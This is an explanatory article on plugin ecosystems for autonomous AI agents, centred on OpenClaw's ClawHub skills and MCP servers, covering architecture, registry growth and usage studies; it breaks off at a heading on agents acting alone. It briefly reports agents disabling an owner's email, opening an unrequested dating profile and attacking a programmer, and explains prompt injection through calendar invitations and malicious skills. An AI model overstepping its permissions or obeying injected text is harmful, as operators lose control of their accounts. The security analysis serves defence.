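# Open-source plugin ecosystems for autonomous AI agents: growth, misuse and oversight

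## What is an agent plugin, and what does installing one do?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. This software is usually called an agent framework, or harness. AutoGPT, from 2023, was an early open-source framework. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer, and users message it through chat apps such as Telegram and Signal.

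A plugin is a third-party extension that lets an agent do something it could not do before, or do it more reliably. Anyone can publish one. There are three kinds: skills, which are folders of written instructions; MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to agents; and code plugins, which are program code that the framework loads into itself. (OpenClaw's documentation uses the bare word "plugin" for code plugins only.)

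### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. It cannot open a file or send an email. It can, however, write a request in a fixed format that names a tool (a function such as "read this file" or "run this command") and supplies the details, and the framework can then act on the request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for that company's agent toolkit, describes a cycle that other frameworks share in its essentials:

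1. The user states a goal. In OpenClaw a timer can also start a run, with nobody at the keyboard.
2. The framework assembles one long text and sends it to the model. This text, the model's context, contains standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. Apart from its training, the model has nothing else to go on.
3. The model replies with ordinary text, with a request for one or more tools, or with both.
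4. The framework runs the tools and adds their output to the context.
5. The framework calls the model again with the longer context. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

In an example from Anthropic, a user asks a model to fix some failing software tests. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It then requests two files. On the third turn, it edits one of them and requests the tests again, which now pass. Its fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix. The user wrote one line, and no human chose any of the commands that followed. Long tasks can take dozens of these steps. Anthropic's toolkit sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer adds one. OpenClaw stops a run after 48 hours by default, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*.

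The framework and the model usually come from different sources. OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, and nobody can recall the copies. Its developers can change the defaults in their next release, but not in copies that people have already modified. Most operators rent the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The framework sends the agent's context to the provider over the internet, and the provider charges for the traffic and can close the account, but does not control the framework. OpenClaw also supports models that run on the user's own hardware through programs such as Ollama, in which case no outside company takes part in the loop.

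### Skills, MCP servers and code plugins

The three kinds of plugin differ in where their code runs and what it can reach.

| Kind | Where its code runs | Whose permissions it has | What enters the model's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Wherever the agent runs commands, normally the user's computer | The agent's, which are usually those of the user's account | Name and description at the start; the full instructions once the model opens them; command output |
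| MCP server | In a separate program, on the user's computer or on a remote machine | Locally, those of the user's account; remotely, whatever the user's key or sign-in allows | Tool names, descriptions and results |
| Code plugin | Inside the framework's own process | The framework's | Whatever the code inserts, possibly nothing |

Skills are the simplest to write. OpenClaw's newer documentation, also titled *Skills*, defines them as "markdown instruction files that teach the agent how and when to use tools". Markdown is plain text with light formatting marks. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Each skill's folder holds a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description.

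Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes when an agent reads each part of a skill. At startup, the framework places only the name and description of each installed skill in the system prompt. If a task seems to match, the model requests the SKILL.md file and the framework adds its whole text to the context. The file may point to further files, which the model opens only if it needs them. An installed skill therefore takes up very little context until it is used. OpenClaw's *Skills* gives the length of the list as 195 characters plus, for each skill, 97 characters and the lengths of its name, description and file path. A skill with a three-letter name, a 76-character description and a 40-character path adds 216 characters, or about 54 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A hundred such skills would take up fewer than 6,000 tokens.

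A skill can also contain scripts. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF forms includes a small Python program that extracts a form's fields. The agent can run the program without loading it or the PDF into the context. This saves tokens and gives the same result every time, but it also means an agent can run code that has never been in the model's context.

An MCP server gives an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to outside software. The framework gets a list of its tools from the server and passes that list to the model, either all at once or, in frameworks that can search for tools, as needed. When the model requests a tool, the framework forwards the request to the server, which runs its own code and returns a result. The model receives the tool's description and output, but not the code behind them.

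An MCP server can limit what an agent does. OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), the manual for a free command-line program called `gog` that works with Google accounts, describes a mode in which `gog` acts as an MCP server. The server offers a fixed list of Google operations, with no general way to run commands, and can only read until the user authorises writing. But these limits apply to the agent calling the server, not to the server itself, which has the same access as any ordinary program on the user's computer. Installing a stranger's MCP server therefore takes about as much trust in the stranger as installing any other program they wrote.

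Code plugins have the deepest access to the agent framework. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* explains that they run in the same process as the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program, with no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach). Through attachment points called hooks, a code plugin can add text to the system prompt, alter a tool request before the framework carries it out, switch to a different model, or answer the user in the model's place. OpenClaw itself considers a malicious code plugin equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside that process. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a vulnerability database entry dated 3 March, records that this is intended, since OpenClaw treats such plugins as trusted code. The author of a code plugin does not need to influence the model, because the code acts regardless of what the model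 decides.

### A calendar skill from installation to answer

A registry is a public catalogue from which users or agents install plugins, and OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. The publisher is the person or account that adds a plugin to the registry. The operator is the person who runs the agent and sets its goals. OpenClaw is designed for one operator per installation, or a team whose members trust each other. Under its *trust model*, anyone who can change the installation's files counts as a trusted operator.

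Suppose an operator wants to ask her agent about her appointments. On ClawHub she finds *Gog*, Steinberger's skill for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google's office services. The listing shows the publisher's account, a version number, a security check marked "Clean" and a one-line install command, `openclaw skills install @steipete/gog`. The check is based on automated scans, and OpenClaw shows their latest results before installation.

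The command puts a folder into the agent's workspace. The folder gives no access to any calendar, and on its own it does nothing. Cut down to the calendar and reworded, its SKILL.md would look like this:

```
---
name: calendar
description: Read and add events in the user's Google Calendar.
---
Use the gog program for questions about the calendar.
List events: gog calendar events <calendarId> --from <iso> --to <iso>
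Ask the user before you create an event.
```

To give the agent access, the operator must also install `gog` and sign in to Google through OAuth. Google then issues the program a token that represents her consent, so the program never handles her password. By default, `gog` keeps the token in the operating system's password store. The sign-in command in Steinberger's skill covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Sheets and Docs, although OpenClaw recommends authorising only the services one needs. An operator who copies that command just to see her appointments therefore also gives the agent access to her mail and files. The standard calendar permission also allows changing events as well as reading them.

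When the next session starts, the skill's name and description are in the system prompt. She writes, "What do I have on Thursday?" The model matches the question to the description and requests the SKILL.md file, and the framework returns its text. The model then requests `gog calendar events` with the calendar's identifier and the start and end of Thursday. The framework runs this command on her computer, under her user account. `gog` fetches her token and queries Google. Google receives a valid request from a program she has authorised, and the token does not show whether she or an agent issued the command. The framework adds the returned events to the context as text and calls the model again, and the model writes her an answer.

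This run uses only the operator's credentials. Steinberger, who published the skill, receives nothing. If the operator rents her model, the model provider receives the text of her appointments.

Now she asks the agent to add a lunch on Thursday to her calendar. Steinberger's file gives no command for creating events, but `gog` can print a full list of its commands, so the agent can find the right one. The skill's instructions therefore don't limit what the agent can do with the program, though the file does end with the line "Confirm before sending mail or creating events."

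### Plain text as control, and the authority behind it

That last line is an instruction to the language model, written in English. If the model follows it, it asks the operator before adding the lunch to her calendar. But `gog` will create the event even if the model overlooks the instruction, because her token permits it. OpenClaw also gives `gog` settings that the program itself enforces, including a read-only switch and a list of permitted commands, but the example commands in Steinberger's skill do not use them.

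Skills are easy to write because plain text can direct an agent's actions. For the same reason, the agent may also act on text that nobody meant as an instruction. The calendar entries arrive in the same context as the operator's question and the skill file, and a stranger may have written one of them, since anyone can send an invitation. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. `gog` can mark outside content as untrusted before it reaches the model, which helps the model distinguish it from instructions, but whether the agent follows it still depends on the model.

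A harmful skill can more easily get an agent to follow its instructions, because the operator installed them for that purpose. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they chose to install, and with skills that software may consist entirely of prose. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, and OpenClaw tells its users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first. A short text file is easier to inspect than a compiled program, but a single command updates every installed skill at once, and users who read the old versions haven't checked what changed.

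How much harm a bad instruction can do depends on what the agent can reach. A SKILL.md file grants no access by itself, but directs how the agent uses the access it already has. Still, *ClawdPwned*, a security audit of ClawHub's skills, is right about the effect of installing one when it describes skills as extensions that "grant agents access to tools, APIs, credentials, and system resources", as the Google sign-in shows. The metadata fields that OpenClaw documents for skills control when a skill loads, for instance only on a Mac or only if a certain program is present. They do not restrict what the agent may do after reading it.

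By default, a skill therefore acts with the agent's full authority. OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off unless the operator turns it on, and runs commands on the host computer without asking. By contrast, Anthropic's toolkit in its default mode requires approval for any tool that no rule allows, and refuses if it has no way to ask for approval. OpenClaw also doesn't keep one skill's secrets separate from another's. When the operator stores a password or access key for a skill in the configuration, OpenClaw puts it in the host process's environment for the length of the run, and commands started from that process would ordinarily inherit it, whichever skill they came from. If the calendar skill's file also contained a line about the operator's documents folder, the agent could open that folder with the same permissions and, unless the model declined, without asking her.

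## Why do independent developers write plugins, and how fast have the collections grown?

ClawHub listed about 33,000 skills in March 2026 and about 65,000 in June. Three years earlier, AutoGPT caused similar excitement and also attracted plugin authors, but interest soon faded. Both projects had the same permissive licence and let a model work through a task unattended, so comparing them helps to narrow down why people write plugins now.

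### AutoGPT in 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it ran on. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT then called GPT-4 repeatedly to split the goals into smaller tasks and work through them, searching the web and saving files as needed. It soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers keep their code.

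A separate GitHub repository collected plugins for AutoGPT. These were Python packages written for AutoGPT's own interface, so developers had to know how to program, and nobody could use the plugins in another agent.

AutoGPT itself often failed. GPT-4's context could hold only part of a long task, so AutoGPT would lose track of what it had already done and repeat the same step, sometimes endlessly. It also built on its own earlier output, including things the model had made up, usually with nobody to correct it. Every step cost money, even if it achieved nothing. OpenAI charged at least $0.03 for every 1,000 tokens that GPT-4 read and $0.06 for every 1,000 it wrote, and AutoGPT had to resend the context each time. At those rates, a step that read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 cost $0.21, and fifty such steps cost $10.50.

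Investors put $12 million into Significant Gravitas that October, so the project survived. But a plugin is of little use if the agent using it rarely finishes a task. By the time OpenClaw appeared, models had become much better at long tasks, and a plugin no longer had to be tied to one framework. MCP was already available, and Anthropic opened its skill format to everyone a few weeks after OpenClaw's first release.

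### OpenClaw's first year

Steinberger sold his document software company in 2021 and then took three years off. In an interview with the Austrian magazine trend (*Chancen der KI*, 2026), he says he built the first version of his agent within an hour. He put it online as Warelay in the last week of November 2025, then renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot at the start of January. After Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, complained about its trademark, he changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January. He didn't like how that sounded and settled on OpenClaw three days later.

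By then the project had gone viral. IBM's *OpenClaw*, an article from around the time of the last renaming, reports over 100,000 stars on GitHub. On 15 February the software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 196,000, along with 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code) from 600 contributors. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so these numbers measure attention, not use.

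In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project's server, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* (2026) quotes his next goal as "an agent that even my mum can use" and reports that he had little interest in building a company. OpenClaw would go to a foundation.

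That foundation introduced itself in mid-2026 as an American non-profit. In its announcement, OpenClaw lists ten full-time staff, including Vincent Koc as chief architect, and names the University of Michigan as the largest donor. OpenAI is another major donor, and Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, still makes the technical decisions. The project's independence therefore depends partly on OpenAI keeping its promise to leave it open. If OpenAI broke that promise, the MIT licence would still allow anyone to continue developing the existing code under another name.

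Version 2.0 followed on 30 August and made installation much simpler. According to OpenClaw, setup starts from whatever the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription or a local model, and the user completes it in a conversation with the agent. Earlier in the year, though, Steinberger had told the news agency AFP, "I purposefully didn't make it simpler so people would stop and read" (*OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*, Dawn). He wanted them to learn first that AI makes mistakes and what prompt injection is. Version 2.0 also added shared sessions for teams. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reads the release as a turn towards companies, at a time when public interest had "cooled off substantially" from its peak in March.

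### How fast ClawHub grew

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) has the best figures on the ClawHub registry. The two Monash University researchers downloaded every public listing on 22 June 2026 and checked on 14 July which ones were still there. They had also crawled the registry in March, but the June crawl overwrote most of those records, so they reconstructed the March total. They counted the 31,031 June listings created by the March cutoff and added the skills found only in archived March records, for a total of 33,399. About 2,400 of the March skills, or 7%, had disappeared by June.

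In June the registry held 65,175 skills, an increase of 95% in 91 days, or about 350 a day. Growth was between 94.8% and 95.1% under all four definitions of a listing that Xiong and Zhang tried. A skill that someone published in April and ClawHub removed in May appears in neither total, so publishers must have uploaded more skills than the net increase.

Most of the growth came in March and April. Of the skills visible in June, 26,229 dated from March and about 15,000 from April, together 63% of the registry. By May, new listings had fallen to a fraction of the March peak. Between 22 June and 14 July, some 4,500 listings appeared and 1,600 disappeared. The total rose by 2,921, to 68,096, a net gain of about 130 a day.

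Work on OpenClaw's own code peaked later. Developers made 2,151 commits in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June. Xiong and Zhang take the drop in June as a sign that activity had peaked. That seems right for the registry but may have been premature for the framework. By OpenClaw's count, version 2.0 took nearly two months and contains over 16,000 accepted pull requests (proposed changes) from 933 contributors, 569 of them new. If each pull request added at least one commit, the project averaged more than 8,000 commits a month in July and August, slightly above the June level.

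The same count indicates how much the maintainers have to read. OpenClaw says those 16,000 were roughly half of all the pull requests it had ever accepted, which implies a total of about 32,000. Xiong and Zhang found 54,118 submissions by mid-July, so at least 22,000 had not been merged.

Downloads were concentrated in a small part of the registry. ClawHub had recorded 62.3 million by 22 June, an average of about 957 per skill, but the median skill had only 515. The top 1%, some 650 skills, accounted for 21% of all downloads and the top 10% for 47%, while the less popular half accounted for 19%. Xiong and Zhang treat these counts as a measure of reported attention rather than active use. A download doesn't show that anyone ran the skill, and it may have been made by a program rather than a person.

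### What attracts plugin authors

Steinberger and others around the project have talked about their motives in interviews. ClawHub's records show when publishers uploaded their skills, but not why, so several of the usual explanations are plausible but unmeasured.

One reason is OpenClaw's MIT licence, which lets developers sell what they build on it. By 2 March people had copied the project to their own GitHub accounts (forked it) 47,700 times, although many developers fork a project only to propose a small change. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argues in IBM's article that OpenClaw challenges the assumption that one company must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security. Useful agents, she says, "can also be community driven". The licence probably matters more to companies that build products on OpenClaw than to people who write skills, who never have to touch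 its code. AutoGPT also had an MIT licence, but its plugin authors still left.

A bigger difference between the two projects is that anyone who can explain a task in plain language can write an OpenClaw skill, whereas an AutoGPT plugin required Python. The OpenClaw foundation claims that many of its users "had never written a line of code before", which fits this explanation, but it gives no numbers. It is unknown how many of ClawHub's publishers cannot program. The 569 newcomers to version 2.0 don't help estimate this, since they worked on the framework, and someone who is new to OpenClaw may have programmed for decades.

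Developers don't even have to write a skill's text themselves. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, notes in an article on OpenClaw that agents can write new skills and keep using them. After talking an agent through a tedious job, an operator can ask it to save the steps as a skill and then publish the folder. Steinberger works in much the same way. The foundation says he "prompted" OpenClaw into existence, and he likes to call pull requests "prompt requests". Skills written by agents could help explain how a registry could gain 26,000 listings in one month, but so could a wave of publicity, and Xiong and Zhang's counts don't separate agent-written skills from those written by people.

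Publishing a skill costs almost nothing. ClawHub hosts it, and companies such as Cloudflare, Vercel and GitHub provide the project's infrastructure. Each operator pays for her own model, so the publisher of a skill that doesn't need its own server pays nothing, however popular it becomes. Someone who has already made a skill for herself needs very little reason to share it. The records are consistent with a lot of casual sharing, since only 41% of listings in June had been updated with a second version. Many of the rest were only two or three months old, however, and some may not have needed a change.

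A shared format also makes writing a skill more worthwhile, because the skill can reach users of several frameworks. However, a skill that relies on one of OpenClaw's own tools may not work elsewhere without editing, and ClawHub's download counts don't show which framework a skill is used in. People can also publish skills on ClawHub that they first wrote for another agent.

Models that could finish long tasks, plain-text plugins and common formats all arrived between AutoGPT's decline and OpenClaw's rise, so comparing the two projects can't show which of these changes mattered most. The sudden peak in activity is better evidence of why the growth came when it did. New skills, bug reports and pull requests all peaked in March, when Franzen says public interest was highest. By May publishing had slumped, although the licence and the basic skill format were the same. Attention probably drew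 publishers in, and low barriers let a great many of them publish at once.

Steinberger himself recommends reputation as a motive. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes him as saying, "Everything you can build can be forked or cloned. But your name cannot." His own career supports the advice. Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all contacted him, trend reports. He had been losing $10,000 a month, and at OpenAI he used about $10 million worth of tokens in September 2026 alone. But he wrote the framework, and someone who publishes one skill among 65,000 is in a very different position. In June, 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, so most had brought their publishers no visible recognition on the site.

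Income is even harder to trace to plugins. The money the sources mention goes to services around OpenClaw. In the interview in Dawn, Steinberger worries about a "cottage industry" of companies that charge to simplify installation. AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the domain name, advertised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw during the Super Bowl. Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name there, and he called it vaporware.

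Many people may write plugins only to solve a problem of their own or to have fun. Steinberger built OpenClaw because it annoyed him that nothing like it existed, and he told AFP that the next innovation could come from "someone who just wants to have fun". He was speaking in Tokyo at a ClawCon, a gathering for enthusiasts, where many of the hundreds of participants had dressed as lobsters. The foundation counts 34 such events in 16 countries within five months. Some publishers have worse intentions. Help Net Security already listed malicious skills among the problems in February, when the registry was less than half its June size. The registry's total includes these malicious skills.

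### Derivatives, rivals and corporate users by December 2026

Xiong and Zhang's count of 68,096 skills is five months old as of December 2026. If the registry had kept growing by 130 skills a day, it would hold about 88,000 by mid-December, but this estimate extrapolates from only three weeks in summer. Growth was slowing before those weeks, and version 2.0 may have sped it up again since.

The framework is still changing in ways that affect plugins. The notes for OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), announce a way to discover installed skills. They also announce support for MCP Apps, an MCP extension that lets a server supply an interactive interface as well as text.

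Large companies have mostly built on OpenClaw instead of developing their own version. Nvidia offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open models and a security layer called OpenShell, so that the whole agent can run on the user's own hardware. Microsoft was slower to adopt it. Nadella compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing a desktop version internally, and it later announced Microsoft Scout, an agent for businesses that uses OpenClaw's technology. At the software company Red Hat, Steve Watt, a vice president in the office of the chief technology officer, describes running OpenClaw for many customers at once on the company's cloud platform, with OpenShell isolating the agents from the underlying systems.

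In China, developers have adapted OpenClaw to work with DeepSeek's models and local messaging apps. The Chinese technology companies Tencent and Z.ai have announced services based on OpenClaw. Tencent also pays full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw's security and on ClawHub, according to the foundation. This funding does not go to the thousands of separate publishers who supply the skills.

Other open-source agents compete directly with OpenClaw. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers (sealed-off environments on the same computer) and has much less code that an attacker could exploit. This makes it attractive to organisations that find OpenClaw's access too broad. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is prominent enough that OpenClaw's documentation has a page on the two projects. A rival that supports the common skill format doesn't have to build a collection from nothing,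 because its users can install many of the skills written for OpenClaw. Users of modified copies of OpenClaw may also install skills from ClawHub without appearing in any count of OpenClaw's users.

It is uncertain how many people use these plugins. In mid-2026 the OpenClaw foundation claimed that 4.5 million "new claws" (agents that run on OpenClaw) were "being born every week", but it did not explain how it counts them or how many stay in use. Fourteen weeks at that rate would produce 63 million claws, more than the number of downloads that ClawHub had recorded for all its skills since the registry opened. Either most claws never install anything from ClawHub, or a large share of them are test installations and short-lived copies. In both cases the weekly figure would greatly overstate the number of people who regularly use an agent with third-party plugins.

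## What do people use the agents and plugins for?

As far as anyone can measure, people use agents and plugins mostly to write and run software. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so researchers have to infer how people use it from the plugins they publish and download, and from what they write about their agents. The most detailed evidence is about MCP servers, which both commercial and open-source agents use.

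### A survey of 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) is a study by Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein dropped duplicates, GitHub projects with no stars and servers whose documentation named no clear tools, and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove pages that weren't servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, about nine per server.

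Claude then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read something, such as a database or a web page. Reasoning tools calculate or plan. Action tools change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Many servers offer more than one type. For example, a file server may have one tool that reads files and another that edits them.

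Claude also matched each tool to a kind of work, using O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The catalogue has 18,796 tasks, too many for one prompt, so Claude first chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task. To check the results, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the labels for reading, reasoning and acting, and on 74% to 78% of the broad fields. The narrower task labels were less reliable, and Stein bases few conclusions on them.

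Software and IT account for 67% of the tools. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the standard sites for JavaScript and Python packages. Counts were available for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. Software and IT servers made up 90% of these downloads. Tools for sales occupations are 10% of all tools but get only 2% of downloads.

Most recorded downloads are also of servers published by companies rather than independent developers. Registered businesses such as Microsoft, Stripe and PayPal published about 5% of the tools, but their servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

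### From reading to acting

Half of the published tools only read information and 36% take actions, but action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among the companies' servers, their share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. The growth came at first from tools for particular programs and services, and later mainly from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools like these, not tied to one service, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of servers that can take actions.

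The 65% action share is based on downloads rather than on what agents do, because Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. An agent that installs a browser server and only reads web pages still adds to the action share. The tool lists come from documentation collected in October 2025 or February 2026, so a download from 2024 may be credited with tools that the server gained later. On npm, the most popular 1% of servers (13 servers) received 79% of the downloads. The trend is therefore best read as a shift in popularity towards a small number of servers that can act.

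### What published skills do

*Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) is a similar study of skills. On 5 February 2026, the researchers collected all 40,285 skills listed on skills.sh, a marketplace that indexes skills kept on GitHub. A language model assigned each skill to a category based on its name and description. The table compares their results with Stein's. The install shares for skills are calculated from the averages they give for each category.

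| Collection | Field | Share of listings | Share of downloads or installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | Software and IT | 68% | 90% |
| MCP servers | Business, finance and customer service | 14% | 5% |
| MCP servers | Research and technical analysis | 7% | 3% |
| MCP servers | Art and culture | 4% | under 1% |
| MCP servers | Everything else | 6% | 1–2% |
| Skills | Software engineering | 55% | 50% |
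| Skills | Content creation | 12% | 17% |
| Skills | Productivity | 11% | 9% |
| Skills | Data and analytics | 11% | 7% |
| Skills | Information retrieval | 5% | 13% |
| Skills | Utilities and other | 7% | 4% |

Software is the largest category in both collections, but the people who install skills seem to have broader interests. Web search skills make up only 1.4% of listings but about 12% of installs. Skills for writing, images, audio and video also have a larger share of installs than of listings. Ling and colleagues think software skills are easy to produce and compete with many near-copies, while a good search skill needs continual maintenance.

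The contrast is partly due to different categories. Stein's field of software and IT includes search tools, which Ling and colleagues count separately. But even adding their retrieval, data and utilities categories to software engineering would bring the total to about 74% of installs, well short of 90%.

ClawHub, OpenClaw's own registry, looks even less technical. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, examined 26,502 ClawHub skills in March and classed just over 30% as developer tools, 10% as product work, 9% as design and 6% as marketing. They matched keywords instead of using a model, so their 30% and the 55% on skills.sh aren't directly comparable. They also found that English skills tend to offer general abilities, such as browser automation or memory, while Chinese skills more often serve one specific purpose, such as making videos, running social media accounts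 or handling finances.

*SkVM* (2026) sorted 15,063 skills with more than 100 downloads and found that 80% either explain how to use a particular program or set out the steps of a task. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of ClawHub's skills include scripts, compared with 12% to 16% in the three other collections it examined.

### What agents did for particular users

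Software development is the best-documented use, because coding agents often sign their work. Stein searched the change histories of MCP servers for these signatures, accounts belonging to AI agents, mentions of AI tools and the tools' settings files. The share of new servers with at least one of these traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so agents now help write most of the new tools that other agents use. Of the 5,494 servers with early traces, 69% had traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

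The true share may be higher, since a developer who copies code from a chatbot leaves no trace. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged some to have AI-written documentation, and Stein's method identified only 28% of those. Some of the increase may come from developers switching from chatbots to agents that leave a record. A settings file shows only that someone prepared a project for an AI tool, not how much the tool wrote.

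Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer, uses OpenClaw agents mainly to manage messages. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents* retells his story from an interview in The New York Times. The agents first took in new clients, answered routine questions and organised financial documents. Later they also judged how urgent each email was, flagged pressing legal issues and prepared preliminary case summaries. Sometimes they wrote to clients to ask for missing details without Bell's immediate involvement. He now mainly reviews their work, and they have sometimes worked faster than he could follow.

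The evidence that agents can find customers is much weaker. A podcast claimed that an OpenClaw agent was earning $8,000 a month by itself. According to ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026), the agent only looked for prospects, sending 350 postcards at a cost of about $20 in tokens and $400 in postage. A human salesperson signed up all 17 clients, and an existing marketing agency did the work. These figures are second-hand, because ClawBeat's article is a machine-written summary of a blog post. The start-up ClawGTM advertises OpenClaw agents that pick out likely buyers, research them and start conversations by email and on LinkedIn. Its launch notice on the site of the investor Y Combinator (*ClawGTM*) is a sales pitch and doesn't show how many buyers replied.

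ClawBeat's *I Ran My Entire Side Business on OpenClaw for 30 Days* (2026), another such summary, describes an operator whose agent repurposed old content, sorted customer support requests and wrote daily briefings. The agent replaced four paid software subscriptions. After a premature product launch and a leaked access key early on, the operator required human approval for anything public.

A much larger set of user accounts suggests that this mixture of useful results and awkward supervision is common. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from the end of January to late April 2026. Using language models, they selected 73,093 that described the writer's own experience and recorded whether the agent had delivered what mattered to the writer, such as reliability or low cost. It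 had done so in 68% of the posts about how well it did a task, 35% of those about the money or effort it took, and 11% of those about risk. Someone who writes about risk has probably just had a scare, so these figures can't be read as failure rates. The posts also don't show how many people use an agent for any particular job.

### What the counts leave out

Like ClawHub's counts, download counts for MCP servers don't measure use, and programs can inflate them. A coding agent that starts each job on a fresh virtual machine may download the same server every time, so one developer can produce many downloads. Agents can also choose skills themselves. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an agent browse for new skills and add them on its own.

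Download counts like ClawHub's are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues found in March that most skills there had 30 to 60 downloads, far below the June median of 515. Crawlers and security scanners that fetch every skill could cause such a rise, as could a change in how the registry counts downloads. *SkVM* found that 89% of 89,280 skills on skills.sh had fewer than 86 downloads. Another marketplace, SkillsMP, shows stars instead of downloads, so a skill's rank can't be compared across marketplaces. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore analyses popularity separately on each site.

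Other errors make use look smaller than it is. The npm and PyPI figures miss copies that a company stores internally, servers that run remotely and need no download, and connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot. Anthropic's *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* describes a plugin that links Claude to services such as QuickBooks and PayPal. Owners tried the plugin at workshops in ten cities. Package download counts would miss most use of such connections. They also miss plugins that firms and individuals write for themselves and never publish, which may include some of the most sensitive ones.

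These gaps probably overstate software's share, since developers are the people most likely to install packages from npm or PyPI. Stein compared the results with use counts from Smithery, which include remote servers. Software and IT had a lower share there, 80% in the main text and 65% or 75% in an appendix table, depending on whether one counts servers or tools. Software is well ahead on all of these figures, but 90% is probably too high for agents as a whole.

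Stein and Ling's team both classified plugins by their publishers' descriptions, which don't always show what agents use the plugins for. A browser tool's description, for example, fits both booking a flight and testing a website. As general-purpose tools become more popular, a list of tools reveals less about the work that agents do with them. Stein therefore suggests studying skills, which often name the task for which an agent should use a general tool.

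### Payments and other costly mistakes

A mistaken payment can be hard to reverse, especially in cryptocurrency. Stein counted 47 MCP servers with payment functions in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, which is 8% of all the servers in the study. The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, while the total number of public tools grew 36-fold. The share of servers that can move money may be below 8%. Stein's text says the payment servers can execute payments, but the chart covers servers with any payment tool, and the lowest level in the classification only displays invoices or past payments. Stein gives no download share for payment servers, but business, finance and customer service together account for 5% of server downloads.

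To find other high-stakes uses, Stein used a survey in which American workers rated how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of that scale, such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, with far more action tools than one would expect given its high stakes. Only a few servers manage medication, file taxes, draft legal documents or navigate drones. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

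Ling and colleagues measured the potential for harm directly, using a language model to rate each skill by the worst that could happen if it went wrong. The model rated 30% of skills at the second-highest level, typically because they can change or send something, and 9% at the highest, which covers running arbitrary commands, handling passwords and moving money. Among software engineering skills, 14% were at the highest level. A routine coding skill can therefore carry more risk than its category suggests, and the same is true of browser tools. If an operator is logged in to her bank, an agent that controls her browser could make a payment there, but Stein's count of payment servers would not include the browser tool.

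## What has happened when agents were left to act on their own?

Agents with little supervision have disabled an owner's email, opened a dating profile nobody had asked for and published an attack on a volunteer programmer. In each case, a person had either given the agent a broad goal or talked it into the act, and it is often hard to tell how much that person steered the agent. The cases below are ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, from a 2023 stunt to a two-week test whose chat logs the researchers published.

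### ChaosGPT

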